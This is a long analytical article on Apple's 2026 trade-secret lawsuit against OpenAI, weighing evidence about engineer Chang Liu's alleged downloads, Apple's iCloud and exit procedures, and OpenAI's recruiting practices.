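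On about 9 February Liu tried to open Apple's network storage, where its engineers keep project files. Another company hosts the storage for Apple, and Apple normally cuts off employees' access when they leave. A bug in the login system let Liu in anyway. He wrote to Peng, "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny", and she replied, "I'm ready." Fortune (2026) reported that Liu already knew about the bug when he left Apple, but according to Apple, he found it two and a half weeks after leaving.

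Apple says he then downloaded presentations, spreadsheets and PDFs, many labelled confidential. One was a compilation of more than a thousand pages about work he and others had done at Apple. Another was a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its main circuit boards, including which equipment can diagnose which problems.

In July Apple spoke only of "dozens" of files. By August, according to Daring Fireball, it had counted 37 documents, which Liu had downloaded on five occasions. Apple supported this with a declaration (a written statement signed under penalty of perjury) by Daniel Roffman, a digital forensics specialist, who documented Liu's access to confidential files after he left. The public version has significant redactions, so outsiders can't easily judge how valuable the files were.

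Some of Apple's allegations don't depend on the storage system. Peng allegedly sent Liu months of updates on Apple's choice of vendors and engineering details. When Liu coached her for her interview, he allegedly told her which confidential material to study. He also allegedly told her how to copy files without getting into "trouble with the security team", and to switch to LINE, a private messaging app, so that Apple wouldn't notice.

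Matthew Kohel, a partner at the law firm Saul Ewing, thought the volume of alleged evidence strengthened Apple's position. In IAM's *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI* (2026), he expected Apple to use the "LOL" message to show malice, which can increase the damages. The sender may have been merely amused by his old employer's poor security, but he almost certainly knew he still had access.

### What the messages contain

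The messages OpenAI published do not include the "LOL" message or anything about preparing for an interview. Most are between Liu and somebody OpenAI calls "Apple Employee #1", who was probably his manager. OpenAI gave the times in UTC, which is eight hours ahead of California in winter, so its date for an evening conversation is usually a day later than the California date.

On 22 January Liu wrote to Employee #1 that they had something to discuss at the office. They then tried to copy files that apparently came to about 200GB, but the drive one of them found held only 64GB. The next morning Employee #1 returned to the office and restarted the transfer with AirDrop, Apple's wireless file sharing. The plan was to finish copying and then click "the sad button" in Workday, a personnel system. The button presumably recorded Liu's departure.

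While Apple was getting files back from Liu, he encouraged it to take more, suggesting that Employee #1 also copy everything else in his iCloud folder. He said most of it was files other people had shared with him, and that some folders held his own notes.

On 27 January Liu told Employee #1 to keep Liu's iCloud account connected for as long as necessary, but to sign out of his iMessages, because things from his new company might start appearing on that laptop. Employee #1 apologised and promised not to look at anything else. On 30 January Liu noticed that the folder was gone from his iCloud. On 31 January Employee #1 signed out of Liu's account and, when prompted, chose not to keep a copy of Liu's data on the computer.

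An Apple employee therefore had access to Liu's private account for about a week. This may be relevant to OpenAI's November countersuit, which accuses Apple of reading a former engineer's iMessages (Pritchard, 2026, *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud*).

The other messages are mostly technical questions. On 27 January Employee #1 asked what the team had decided about shipping something, and told Liu he was the best person to ask "Even if you don't work here anymore". Liu answered within about five minutes. On 14 February Employee #1 asked for a quick refresher on another subject and the name of an electrical engineer who might know about it. Liu explained what he thought it was, but said the people involved were "also in my court now", which probably means they had also gone to OpenAI.

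Employee #1 then seems to have sent Liu an Apple schematic, or part of one. OpenAI redacted it but labelled it as a schematic, and in the accompanying text Employee #1 teases Liu for not having documented something properly on it. This is the only Apple document that Liu appears to receive in the published messages, and he hadn't asked for it. OpenAI could fairly cite it as evidence that Apple's staff were casual about secrets, but it's one schematic, and Apple is complaining about 37 downloads.

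On 5 March one of the Apple employees, probably Employee #1 again, started a group conversation and asked Liu to confirm how some components were powered and whom to contact about one of them. Liu told the group to look in "our team box folder", described what should be there, and named several people who could help. One recipient offered to put the others in touch with those people. About two minutes after Liu's answer, another recipient wrote, "this is highly irregular, please remove me from this thread". Employee #1 thanked Liu and told the others they would continue internally.

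Liu had only answered a question from his old team, so "highly irregular" is at least as much a criticism of the person who asked as of Liu. But at least one person at Apple saw immediately that an OpenAI engineer shouldn't be in the conversation.

In the published messages, Liu's former colleagues ask him what he remembers and whom they should talk to. Nobody asks him to download a file from Apple's network storage or to send one.

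### Were these the same files?

| Dates in 2026 | Storage system | Who asked | What changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–31 January | Liu's personal iCloud account | Unclear, but Liu encouraged it | Apple recovered files from Liu |
| 27 January and 14 February | None mentioned | An Apple employee | Liu gave answers and suggested a contact; the employee apparently sent him a schematic |
| 5 March | A team "box folder" | An Apple employee | Liu described where to look and named contacts |
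| About 9 February to 27 April | Apple's third-party cloud storage | Apple employees, according to OpenAI; Apple says Liu had no permission | Liu downloaded 37 documents, according to Apple |

Apple had already made this distinction in its injunction motion of 3 August, which OpenAI was responding to. In the passage Daring Fireball quotes, Apple acknowledged that Liu had helped his old team recover files from his iCloud account and had kept answering questions, including about where to find things. But Apple added in a footnote that the downloads central to its motion "are not based on iCloud activity" and came from Apple's third-party cloud storage.

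The distinction matters because Apple employees use personal iCloud accounts for work, so they can easily leave with company files they never meant to take. Liu's January messages fit that explanation well. The network storage is different, since Apple says Liu selected the files there and downloaded them. (The footnote doesn't clear him over iCloud, though. Apple said it still wanted to find out which confidential files he had opened through his personal accounts.)

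OpenAI blurred the two when it wrote that Apple "only now admits" that its employees had asked Liu for help "to locate this information". Here "this information" can only mean the confidential information Apple accuses him of accessing. Apple had admitted only that colleagues asked him about some information, and it said in the next sentence that this could not explain the downloads.

The dates make it unlikely that the files discussed in the messages are the ones Apple says Liu downloaded, though both sides have redacted too much for an outsider to match them by name. When Liu first got into the storage, on about 9 February, the most recent technical question OpenAI has published was nearly two weeks old, and he had already answered it. OpenAI published no requests from the seven weeks after 5 March, a period when Apple says he was still downloading files.

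The "box folder" is the only real overlap between the messages and the accusation. John Gruber of Daring Fireball is almost certain that the third-party storage is Box, a commercial service that he says people use throughout Apple. If he is right, Liu's message of 5 March was about the same system as the alleged downloads, and Liu might have opened a file there to check his answer. That could account for one of the five occasions. It does less to explain the other four, because Liu was telling his former colleagues where to look, and they could presumably open their own team's folder without him.

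Suppose a teacher leaves her school for a rival. She lets her old colleagues collect the school's textbooks from her garage and answers their questions about the timetable. Later the school accuses her of going into its office on five nights and copying exam papers. Her messages about the textbooks are genuine and reflect well on her, but they don't explain what she was doing in the office, even if she once told a colleague which cabinet the exam papers were in.

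Gruber concluded that the messages did not contradict any of Apple's claims. He is right about the downloads but otherwise a little hard on OpenAI. In its complaint, Apple said Liu ignored its exit procedures and kept a computer, but did not mention that he spent the following week helping his old team get its files back. Apple added this only in August.

### Was he doing it for Apple?

OpenAI's lawyers made a better argument in court, one that addresses what Apple alleges, unlike the remarks about iCloud. In their 31 August filing opposing an injunction, they wrote that Liu had opened the documents "on behalf of Apple employees, for Apple work purposes", and that the documents were irrelevant to his job at OpenAI, according to Welch (2026), in *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs*. OpenAI had similarly argued in its motion to dismiss that Liu was simply helping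 a former Apple colleague find information for their own work, as MacRumors reported.

The wording may be deliberate. According to the complaint, Apple's terms of use allow access to the network storage only "for work purposes".

The argument also has some support. Peng was an Apple employee until 16 April, and Apple says Liu sent her links to files in the storage. If she needed some of them for her job, he was doing her a favour, though he had no right to do it that way. The published messages show that he liked to help and that people at Apple kept asking him to.

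But Apple says Liu was helping Peng prepare for an interview at OpenAI, which is not Apple work. Peng also left Apple eleven days before the last occasion, 27 April, so OpenAI needs a request from another Apple employee to explain what Liu was doing in the storage that day. To cover all five occasions, OpenAI would have to show that someone at Apple had asked him for something each time, and the published messages include only one plausible candidate.

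Even requests covering every file Liu opened might not be a complete defence. Under Apple's employee agreement, he needed Apple's written consent to use or disclose its information after he left. An iMessage from a colleague is in writing, but it's doubtful that the colleague could consent on Apple's behalf. The requests would help Liu more on the question of malice. If he opened the files because his old team was stuck, he wasn't behaving like a thief, even if he should have told them to ask someone else.

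In its brief of 19 August, Apple also objected that OpenAI's motion to dismiss relied on "improper extrinsic evidence", Cult of Mac reported. Apple presumably meant the messages, among other things. The objection doesn't apply to the injunction request, because the court considers outside evidence when deciding it.

### What Apple found on the laptop

Apple's own brief, filed on 31 August, went well beyond the original accusation. Liu's lawyers had recently handed over the MacBook he had used since leaving Apple, which largely settles whether he kept one. 9to5Mac's *Apple reveals ‘shocking evidence’ from ex-employee’s MacBook in OpenAI suit* lists four findings from Apple's first examination of the laptop.

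The most serious accusation, apart from a charge that Liu tried to have evidence destroyed, is that he used an Apple file in his work at OpenAI. Apple says that in March he ran a simulation of a confidential circuit schematic in LTspice, a program for electrical engineers. In messages from around that time, he said his AI "agent" had learned to run LTspice and review the results. He did this on a Mac mini, which later synced with the MacBook through iCloud. Apple found out about the simulation through iCloud, although its main claims are not about iCloud. It now wants to examine the Mac mini as well.

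If Apple is right, OpenAI was wrong to call all of the documents irrelevant to Liu's job. The simulation wouldn't have been for "Apple work purposes" either, unless somebody at Apple had asked him to run it. The schematic may not be the one Employee #1 apparently sent him in February, because Apple says he downloaded this one.

Apple argued more broadly that if an AI agent or model learns from a trade secret, this "may create irreversible and continually propagating uses" of the secret. That depends on what the agent in this case learned. Liu reportedly said it had learned to use LTspice, and an agent can run a program and read the output without anyone training the underlying model on the file. Apple would have a much better reason to worry if the schematic or the results ended up in a model's training data.

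Apple also says that Liu "and others at OpenAI were well-aware" of his access to the storage. In its post of 3 August, OpenAI described former employees who still have access to Apple's files "despite not wanting them or even being aware of them". That description never fitted the "LOL" message, and it fits this finding even less. Apple has added little if "others" means only Peng, who had known since February, but the finding could matter a great deal to OpenAI's liability if the word includes Liu's managers.

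The fourth finding is weak. Apple says Liu used a tool at OpenAI with the same name as one of Apple's internal engineering tools. Daring Fireball's *Apple Reveals Forensic Evidence From Chang Liu’s MacBook in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces the full allegation, a heading and two sentences. Gruber wasn't sure what Apple was alleging, and thought Apple had probably found emails or messages in which Liu mentioned the tool, rather than the tool itself. Liu may have taken Apple's software with him, or engineers at OpenAI may have built their own version and kept a familiar name.

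Apple complained that the defendants had chosen not to inspect the laptop and had offered theories that its contents disproved. If so, OpenAI based its account of Liu's behaviour on less evidence than it could have had.

### The charge that Liu tried to destroy evidence

Apple's remaining finding is that when Liu learned of its internal investigation, he sent a colleague at OpenAI instructions for destroying evidence, and she confirmed that she would follow them. TechRepublic's *Apple-OpenAI Fight Escalates With New MacBook Evidence* identifies the colleague as Peng.

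Welch reported this as a claim that OpenAI was "actively destroying crucial evidence". The finding is narrower, because it concerns one employee who gave instructions and another who agreed to follow them. Apple told the court that "evidence is being destroyed", but in its summary of the finding, it doesn't identify anything that Peng deleted or suggest that OpenAI told either employee to delete evidence.

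The summary also doesn't date the exchange, but it presumably took place after Peng changed jobs in April, since Apple describes her as an OpenAI colleague. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI agreed to preserve evidence after Apple sued, so instructions sent after that agreement would embarrass the company far more than instructions sent in the spring. Either way, the allegation is bad for Liu. Apple says he acted after learning that he was under investigation, which makes an innocent reason for deleting things seem less likely.

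The defendants answered in late September, after Apple had filed another round of evidence with declarations from Roffman and four other experts. They asked the court to strike Roffman's new declaration and its five exhibits, according to The News International's *Apple's new evidence sparks pushback from OpenAI lawyers* (2026). They argued that Roffman had used evidence Apple already had and had quoted Liu's messages selectively. If the court kept his material, they wanted it to give equal consideration to a new declaration in which Liu gave his own account of the messages and the activity on his devices.

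The objection about timing does not affect whether Roffman was right. Quoting selectively would be a more serious fault, and it is easy to do with informal messages between friends. The usual remedy is to read the whole conversation.

Liu's declaration deserves some weight because he knows what he meant and could face penalties for lying. But he is a defendant explaining his messages after Apple accused him, whereas he wrote the messages without expecting a judge to read them. Where the declaration and the messages conflict, the messages are probably better evidence, provided they are complete.

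Apple replied on 5 October that OpenAI's objection to the new evidence went beyond what the court's rules allow (Mendes, 2026, *Apple accuses OpenAI of improperly adding new arguments to trade secrets case*). Ten days later, MacDailyNews' *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed in court not to use the alleged secrets. The agreement restricts what OpenAI can do from now on but doesn't establish why Liu opened the files. His full correspondence with Peng, including anything that survives on LINE, would be much more useful for that than the messages OpenAI chose to publish. The court has since ordered OpenAI to respond to Apple's early requests for evidence.

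## Did Apple's own iCloud rules and leaving procedures cause the problem?

Apple's rules have left former employees with confidential files they never tried to keep, so the "residual access" OpenAI complains about is a real problem, though mostly a different one from the problem in the lawsuit. Apple says Liu downloaded the files from third-party storage, where he had to log in and choose them himself. OpenAI's argument is much stronger for people who merely have Apple material on an old laptop.

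### How work files get into personal accounts

iCloud, Apple's online storage service, keeps the same files on all of a person's devices. It works through a personal account, usually called an Apple ID. At the beginning of August the technology news site The Information reported that many of OpenAI's hires from Apple still had access to Apple files because of how the company uses iCloud.

According to the passages quoted by Gruber (2026), Apple often gives new employees an iPhone and a Mac, pays for plenty of iCloud storage, and encourages them to use it with their existing Apple ID. Colleagues then share internal documents with that account because an iPhone can have only one primary Apple ID at a time. Anyone who wants to keep work and home apart has to carry two iPhones, and most people choose not to.

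Apple has a partial fix. Since the late 2010s, it has provided a managed iCloud folder for work, which disappears from an employee's account when they leave, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple's secrecy efforts partly undermined by lax work iCloud policy*. But many internal documents are stored among the employee's own files instead, and Apple doesn't remove those automatically.

Gruber added a technical reason why former employees can still have access to shared files. An Apple ID belongs to a person and can have several email addresses attached. Someone who leaves Apple loses the company address but keeps the account, so anything a colleague shared with the account is still there. Gruber thought this was a humane way to treat people's digital identity but noted that most companies don't handle work files this way.

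iMessage has the same weakness. Former employees can keep their chats and any files people sent them that way, according to MacRumors' *Apple's iCloud File Sharing Left Ex-Employees With Access to Secret Documents* (2026). Slack, the workplace chat service, doesn't, because Apple controls the login and cuts it off.

### One engineer's files

Nora is an invented engineer who leaves Apple on a Friday. She has worked with six documents:

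- **A test plan in the managed work folder.** Apple removes the folder, and the plan goes with it.
- **A launch schedule that a colleague shared with her Apple ID, outside the folder.** It stays in her iCloud, and her own laptop keeps downloading the latest version. On Monday she gets a notification that somebody has changed the date.
- **A photo of a prototype that someone sent her by iMessage.** It stays on her phone until she deletes it.
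- **A Slack discussion about a faulty part.** She can no longer log in to read it.
- **A circuit drawing on the third-party network storage.** She can't log in there either, unless something is wrong with the login system.
- **A list of suppliers.** She emailed it to her private address on Thursday night.

Nora goes home with the schedule, the photo and the supplier list. She did nothing to keep the schedule or the photo and may have forgotten them, but she chose to take the supplier list. If a bug left the network storage open to her, she could also get the circuit drawing, but she would have to go in and fetch it.

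The messages OpenAI published give an incomplete example. About a week after leaving Apple, Liu noticed that the folder was gone from his iCloud, presumably because Apple had removed it. If so, the automatic removal worked, but not immediately.

The colleague who was copying Liu's files saw an alert that "Chang" had joined a spreadsheet of travel plans. The alert made the colleague nervous enough to record Liu's departure before the transfer had finished. Liu said he didn't think he had the file and suggested it was another Chang, which may well be right. But the colleague handling his departure couldn't tell from the alert whether Liu had just opened an Apple document.

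### What former employees told The Information

The Information spoke to more than half a dozen people who had left Apple over the past decade. According to MacRumors' summary of their accounts, documents they had worked with at Apple, including plans for product launch events, kept syncing to their personal devices after they left. Some got notifications when former colleagues updated a file, and some were too frightened to delete anything in case Apple noticed. They also said Apple did not look hard enough for stray files when people left.

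Half a dozen accounts are too few to show how common this is, and former employees have a reason to say they kept material by accident. But the accounts are consistent with how iCloud works, and Apple did not deny them.

Before Apple sued, its lawyers had begun writing to some of its former employees at OpenAI to say that they had confidential material. People familiar with the matter told The Information that many of these employees had it because of Apple's policy. The Irish Times' *Apple targets dozens of OpenAI employees with legal letters* (2026) reported that about 40 people received the letters, which told them to preserve documents and meet Apple's lawyers. Someone in Nora's position may be destroying evidence if she deletes the launch schedule, but keeping it leaves her in possession of Apple's material.

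Apple told The Information that "Nothing in the filing relates to documents shared by, or stored in, iCloud". Apple also said it doesn't pursue legal claims against former employees who accidentally keep its documents in their personal iCloud accounts.

The first statement fits Apple's main accusation against Liu, but it was soon outdated because Apple also asked about his iCloud activity, and used evidence from it, in its August filings.

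The second statement depends on who decides what counts as an accident. Apple has sued over conduct that sounds deliberate. In 2025, according to MacRumors, it accused Di Liu, a former engineer on its Vision Pro headset, of downloading thousands of documents to his personal cloud storage shortly before he left for Snap. A stern letter also doesn't count as a legal claim.

Apple also implicitly admitted that some people accidentally keep its files, since it wouldn't otherwise need a policy for such cases. 9to5Mac's *Apple lawsuit against OpenAI says iCloud mess didn't play a role* similarly concluded that Apple had tacitly acknowledged the iCloud problem, which it called a significant security hole.

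### How OpenAI's argument developed

OpenAI's lawyers were already blaming Apple's procedures two weeks before the post. In the 20 July email that Daring Fireball quoted, Patrick Curran told Apple that it had caused the situations it was complaining about, "including through your own procedures and decisions", but he didn't say which ones.

In its post, OpenAI said that Apple commonly fails to manage access when people leave, and it put "residual access" in quotation marks as though the phrase were Apple's. The post did not mention iCloud, but OpenAI raised it in the motion to dismiss filed two days later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants Apple's trade-secrets case thrown out*, OpenAI argued that Apple had encouraged staff to use personal iCloud accounts for work and had reviewed their personal iMessages on company devices. OpenAI wrote that Apple could not turn "the foreseeable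 consequences of its own systems and policies" into evidence of theft.

OpenAI took a harsher tone in its opposition to the injunction, filed on 31 August. "This dispute is a mess of Apple's own making," it wrote, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself To Blame in Trade-Secret Fight* (2026) reported. Axios quoted another line, that Apple "cannot use its own sloppy procedures to blame others for its own mess".

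OpenAI also argued that Apple's practice of escorting people off campus as soon as they resign leaves them almost no time to return equipment, hand over their work or transfer files, according to Qureshi (2026) in *OpenAI Hits Back at Apple, Slams Company's "Sloppy" Exit Policies*. This criticism is sensible, because an employer that mixes its files with employees' family photos should probably give them an afternoon to separate the two.

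But that explanation doesn't fit either of the men Apple sued. Liu's messages show that on his last day he and his colleague arranged to meet at a coffee machine in the early afternoon, and about three hours later one of them was "Still copying". Liu also allegedly ignored Apple's request for an exit interview, and Tan had months to hand over his work. Tan said in the August filing that he had returned all his prototypes and kept only non-confidential material, such as a standard exit checklist. The checklist may be the document on departure security that Apple says he shared with recruits. Apple says that document was marked "Need to Know".

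The escort policy may matter more for other hires. Apple alleges that Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, warned recruits not to say they were joining OpenAI, so that they could stay at Apple for as long as possible. That warning makes sense only if Apple hurries such people out, so it supports OpenAI's description of the policy. But if Apple is right that Tan was helping people get around the exit procedures, OpenAI can hardly blame Apple for their failure.

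### How Apple answered

Apple described its precautions in the complaint, before OpenAI attacked them. According to 9to5Mac's summary, they include regular confidentiality training, the return of company devices, and exit interviews to check that people no longer have access to confidential material.

The login bug is harder for Apple to explain away because it is the clearest example of a failure to cut off a former employee's access. By Apple's own dates, Liu could access the storage for eleven weeks. Apple says the bug was rare and previously unknown, and that it fixed the problem quickly after discovering it.

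Apple also made a much better argument in a footnote to the complaint. It wrote that the bug affected a few other people and that, according to its server logs, none of them appears to have opened or taken confidential files. Apple was still investigating at the time. If that finding holds up, the others had the same residual access as Liu but didn't open or take such files, which makes it difficult to blame the bug for what he did.

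On 19 August Apple answered the motion to dismiss. It accused OpenAI of relying on "distortion" and "speculation", as MacRumors (2026) reported, and argued that the two sides should settle their factual disputes through discovery. Apple didn't need to defend its iCloud policy at that stage, because a judge deciding the motion has to assume that Liu took the files and doesn't need to consider whether Apple made it easy.

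### Why it could matter legally

An owner's carelessness can mean that information does not qualify as a trade secret, but it is not a general excuse for taking one. Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, whom 9to5Mac cited, said that trade secret cases often depend on whether the owner took "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret.

Apple's precautions had to be "reasonable", not perfect, and they need not have been equally good for every document. Nora had the launch schedule on her personal laptop with Apple's encouragement, so OpenAI could argue that Apple hadn't protected it properly. The circuit drawing was behind a login that normally stops working when people leave. Apple could therefore lose on the schedule and still win on the drawing. OpenAI keeps demanding that Apple identify its secrets partly because, until Apple does, nobody can check how well it protected each one.

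AppleInsider's *It's not our fault if you can't keep trade secrets* (2026) drew on a conversation with an attorney and predicted that the defence probably wouldn't go well for OpenAI. That seems right for the files Apple cares about most, because a gap in iCloud is weak evidence that Apple was careless with a different storage system.

The iCloud policy is also relevant to what people knew, and it helps OpenAI more on this point. Nora received the launch schedule properly, as part of her job. If she has forgotten it and never uses it or shows it to anyone, she has not acquired it by improper means. She could lose this protection if Apple's lawyers tell her in writing that she has the schedule, because she could then no longer say she didn't know.

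OpenAI could therefore use the argument against some of the newer accusations. Apple says the employees it added in August "retained or used" its information, according to Law360, and calls this "misappropriation at the organizational level". Anyone who only retained a file may be in Nora's position, and a forgotten file in a personal account is weak evidence against OpenAI as an organisation. The argument doesn't help the employee who allegedly took screenshots before an interview, because that would have been deliberate.

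Apple's iCloud policy also doesn't explain much of the original complaint. It has nothing to do with the allegations about the metal-finishing process or about bringing parts to an interview. Apple also alleges that Tan and others emailed confidential information to themselves before they left. The policy could make this look less sinister, since someone whose work and private accounts are already mixed might do it without much thought, but they would still have had to send the emails themselves. Whether Apple took "reasonable measures" to protect its secrets matters much less to the contract claims, which don't depend on a file being a trade secret.

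The argument also has a drawback for OpenAI, because a judge has more reason to order people to return Apple's files if former employees commonly still have them.

### Rivos said it first

The chip start-up Rivos blamed Apple's iCloud practices three years before OpenAI did. MacRumors' *Apple to Settle Trade Secret Lawsuit With SoC Startup Rivos* (2024) reports that Apple sued Rivos in May 2022, after it had hired more than 40 Apple employees, alleging that at least two of them had taken gigabytes of files about Apple's chip designs. The case went to Judge Davila, who now has the OpenAI case.

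Rivos and six former Apple employees countersued in September 2023. They said Apple let staff keep work documents in iCloud and iMessage but didn't inspect those accounts when employees left (Nayak, 2023, *Apple tries to 'thwart emerging startups through anticompetitive measures,' alleges Rivos*). They also said Apple's Intellectual Property Agreement was broad enough to cover anything an employee "learned" at work, and asked the court to declare such restrictions unenforceable.

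Rivos went further than OpenAI by suggesting that Apple might have acted deliberately. It wrote that Apple let people leave with its material "whether by neglect or as part of a planned effort" to create a pretext for suing. MacRumors' summary of The Information's report leaves out "neglect" and presents the plan as Rivos's whole claim. Neglect is far easier to believe, so OpenAI was wise to go no further than "sloppy". The plan would have required Apple to put its own secrets at risk for years just to have grounds to sue, and the wish to carry only one iPhone explains the policy well enough.

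Apple's case against Rivos casts some doubt on its claim that it never sues people over accidents. In 2023 Davila dismissed Apple's trade secret claims against two of the engineers because, as the law firm Proskauer explained, still having access to Apple files on synced drives was not enough to suggest misappropriation. Apple may have believed both engineers kept the files on purpose, but it hadn't alleged enough to show that.

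Apple called the counterclaims "meritless" that November (Lienhard, 2023, *Apple Slams Rival's 'Meritless' Counterclaims In IP Row*). Three months later, the companies reached a deal that allowed Apple to have Rivos's systems forensically examined so that any confidential Apple information could be found and removed (Berg, 2024, *Apple, Rivos On The Way To A Deal In Trade Secrets Fight*). In October 2026, OpenAI accepted a similar first step when it agreed to collect forensic images (complete copies) of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*).

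The Rivos case settled, so apparently no one ruled on whether Apple's iCloud practices were to blame. The case may still help OpenAI, because Rivos described the gap in those practices to Apple in a 2023 court filing. The Information found that Apple was still encouraging new employees to use their personal accounts in 2026. It is harder to call Apple's precautions reasonable if it left the gap open for three years after Rivos pointed it out.

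## Does OpenAI have, or want, Apple's trade secrets?

OpenAI said it has none of Apple's trade secrets, but it can't know that, and a few of its employees probably had confidential Apple material on the day it said so. It is harder to settle whether OpenAI wanted any. Apple's evidence comes mostly from messages about job interviews, in which Tang Tan and his colleagues asked candidates to bring hardware and discuss unreleased products. OpenAI has a decent explanation for the hardware requests but a much weaker one for the questions about unreleased products.

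### Having, wanting and using

OpenAI wrote, "we do not have, nor want, any of their trade secrets", which is a claim about both what it has and what it wants. Most readers will also take this to mean that OpenAI isn't using Apple's secrets, which follows if OpenAI doesn't have them.

A single Apple secret on an OpenAI server would disprove OpenAI's "do not have" claim, but proving the claim would require searching everywhere a secret could be. 9to5Mac reported that Apple wanted nearly that broad a search before it sought an injunction, with forensic inspections of devices, cloud storage, email and workplace chat. In October, Judge Davila said that inspecting every device and repository with Apple secrets on it sounded like a "huge ask", Claims Journal reported. Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that Apple would limit itself to a small number of people. He said OpenAI had "a few bad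 apples", not 400, and that OpenAI knew who they were.

Even a complete search would miss what people remember. An engineer who deleted a file could still remember which battery supplier kept failing Apple's tests.

A company can only partly know what material hundreds of recent hires still have from their former employers. It can search its own servers, have recruits sign a statement that they brought nothing with them, and ask them again if it is sued. But it can't search their home laptops or personal iCloud accounts, and the people with the most to hide have the most reason to lie. Asking is still worthwhile. The questionnaires that OpenAI's lawyer objected to in July would have been tedious, but OpenAI would have learned something from them.

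OpenAI also had a specific reason for doubt. Apple said in its 3 August filing, according to MacRumors, that several former employees now at OpenAI had contacted it since the lawsuit began about returning Apple devices they had kept. The devices may not contain any trade secrets, and the former employees were trying to return them, but OpenAI published its flat denial that evening.

OpenAI could answer that an employee's laptop is not OpenAI's. In a brief filed in late August, it objected that "allegations concerning one person somehow become acquisition or use by another", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI renews push to get Apple’s trade secret theft lawsuit tossed*. That objection is fair if somebody has a forgotten file at home, but weak if the person is OpenAI's chief hardware officer, interviewing candidates on its behalf.

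The claim about motive needs different evidence, because it depends on whether OpenAI's managers asked for Apple's trade secrets, rewarded people who brought them, or ignored it when people did. Instructions to staff, interview notes and hiring decisions would show this. The best evidence that OpenAI used the secrets would be design files, test records and orders to suppliers. OpenAI has most of these documents. On 13 October Davila told it to hand over some documents sooner, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

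### Tan's interviews

Apple says Tan asked a candidate "What's the plan[?]" for an unannounced Apple product, referring to it by its internal code name. He also allegedly told a woman who still worked at Apple to "bring some parts [she] worked on", such as batteries, main circuit boards and shields, and said it might be good to show them to the other interviewers.

Other interviewers at OpenAI allegedly also asked for "Actual parts" as "props", including housings and back glass in different colours. Candidates had to prepare a "Technical Deep Dive" with slides, and OpenAI's instructions mentioned design files, prototypes, the choice of components and dealings with vendors.

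Much of this is ordinary in hardware recruiting, where an interviewer wants to know what a candidate built. According to iClarified (2026), OpenAI says Tan asked for "shipped" parts and calls this a common and innocuous way for applicants to discuss their work. Anyone can buy an iPhone and take it apart, so a part from a phone already on sale isn't secret. If the word "shipped" comes from Tan's own messages, Apple left out something important when it quoted them.

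Apple replied that nobody needs a "show and tell" for products already in the public domain, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple hits back at OpenAI’s bid to dismiss lawsuit*. This is a bit glib, since an engineer can explain a circuit board much better with the board on the table. Apple would do better to argue that a part can be public while the reasons behind it are not. For example, anyone who opens a device can see where a component sits, but only someone who worked on the board might know that it was moved because prototypes overheated. The word "shipped" also doesn't apply to the prototypes that were requested.

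One candidate wrote that he was "surprised people have brought" parts, because he hadn't known they could take them from the office. He evidently thought OpenAI meant parts from work, and he seems to have heard that other candidates had brought some. Apple offers no stronger evidence that the requests succeeded.

The questions about unreleased products are harder to explain. Apple says that a candidate took screenshots and downloaded files about a highly confidential project in the hours before an interview with Tan, and that Tan then asked about it. In another case, Liu allegedly told Peng that a former Apple employee had "fumbled" Tan's questions about a top-secret product. Liu's account is second-hand, and a candidate who fumbled may not have given much away. But Liu apparently concluded that Peng should study harder, so he must have thought good answers would help her get the job.

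OpenAI replied that Apple was filling gaps in its evidence with assumptions. It said Apple treats a request for parts as proof that OpenAI received secrets, a download before an interview as proof of disclosure during the interview, and a question about a project as proof that the candidate answered it. This is a sensible defence against misappropriation, since OpenAI acquires nothing by asking a question that gets no useful answer. But it doesn't support the "nor want" part of OpenAI's response. If Tan asked about Apple's plans for an unannounced product, he wanted to know them, whether or not anybody told him.

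OpenAI also gave the court a website that lists Apple code names, according to MacRumors, presumably to show that the names aren't secret. That may be true, but Tan already knew the code name and was asking for the plan.

OpenAI says Tan told his staff not to use other companies' confidential information. Dated emails or training slides containing that instruction would be good evidence, especially if they were from before the lawsuit. OpenAI published dozens of Liu's messages that evening but no instruction from Tan. Evidence that Tan gave the instruction also wouldn't show that he followed it himself.

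Apple says it has seen no evidence that OpenAI tried to stop candidates from disclosing confidential information. But Apple was looking at laptops its own employees had used. If Tan began every interview by warning the candidate not to reveal anything secret, those laptops wouldn't necessarily contain a record of it.

### How to leave Apple

Apple says OpenAI advised recruits to keep their next employer secret and told them how to avoid the "dreaded walk out" from Apple's premises. Apple also alleges that OpenAI told them they "won't sign anything at the exit interview" and should let OpenAI know "asap" if Apple asked them to sign something.

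None of this shows that anybody took a file. People hide a new job for many reasons, such as to earn another month's salary or say a proper goodbye. A recruit may well want a lawyer to read a document before she signs it, and she has already signed Apple's employee agreement, so refusing to sign a reminder of it doesn't release her from it. Apple also objects that OpenAI helped people stay for the standard two weeks, and in the next paragraph that people leaving for OpenAI failed to give two weeks' notice. Some may have done one and some the other, but it is hard to see a single scheme in both.

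The internal Apple document that Tan and his colleagues allegedly shared with recruits is more awkward for OpenAI. Apple says OpenAI's staff called it "a checklist that Tang put together". Cult of Mac reported that OpenAI told the court Tan kept it because he wanted new hires to follow the procedures correctly. That could be true, since an employee who knows Apple will want her devices back can have them ready when she leaves.

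But Apple says it has noticed a pattern of employees leaving for OpenAI and ignoring its security staff's attempts to arrange exit reviews. If OpenAI circulated the checklist to help people comply, it didn't work well. The advice may show only that OpenAI wanted its recruits to leave without a fuss, but it also made Apple less likely to discover what they had with them.

### The suppliers

If Apple is right about the metal-finishing partner, somebody acting for OpenAI pretended to have Apple's permission to use a process. That would mean they wanted the process and knew it was an Apple secret, since they would have had no reason to fake permission unless they knew they needed it.

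The partner works with Apple on industrial design, and its agreements also reserve some of its facilities for Apple alone. Apple says Tan and other former executives knew about the restrictions on the partner's work, and that OpenAI or io received products made with the secret process. Receiving those products would mean using the secret as well as acquiring it.

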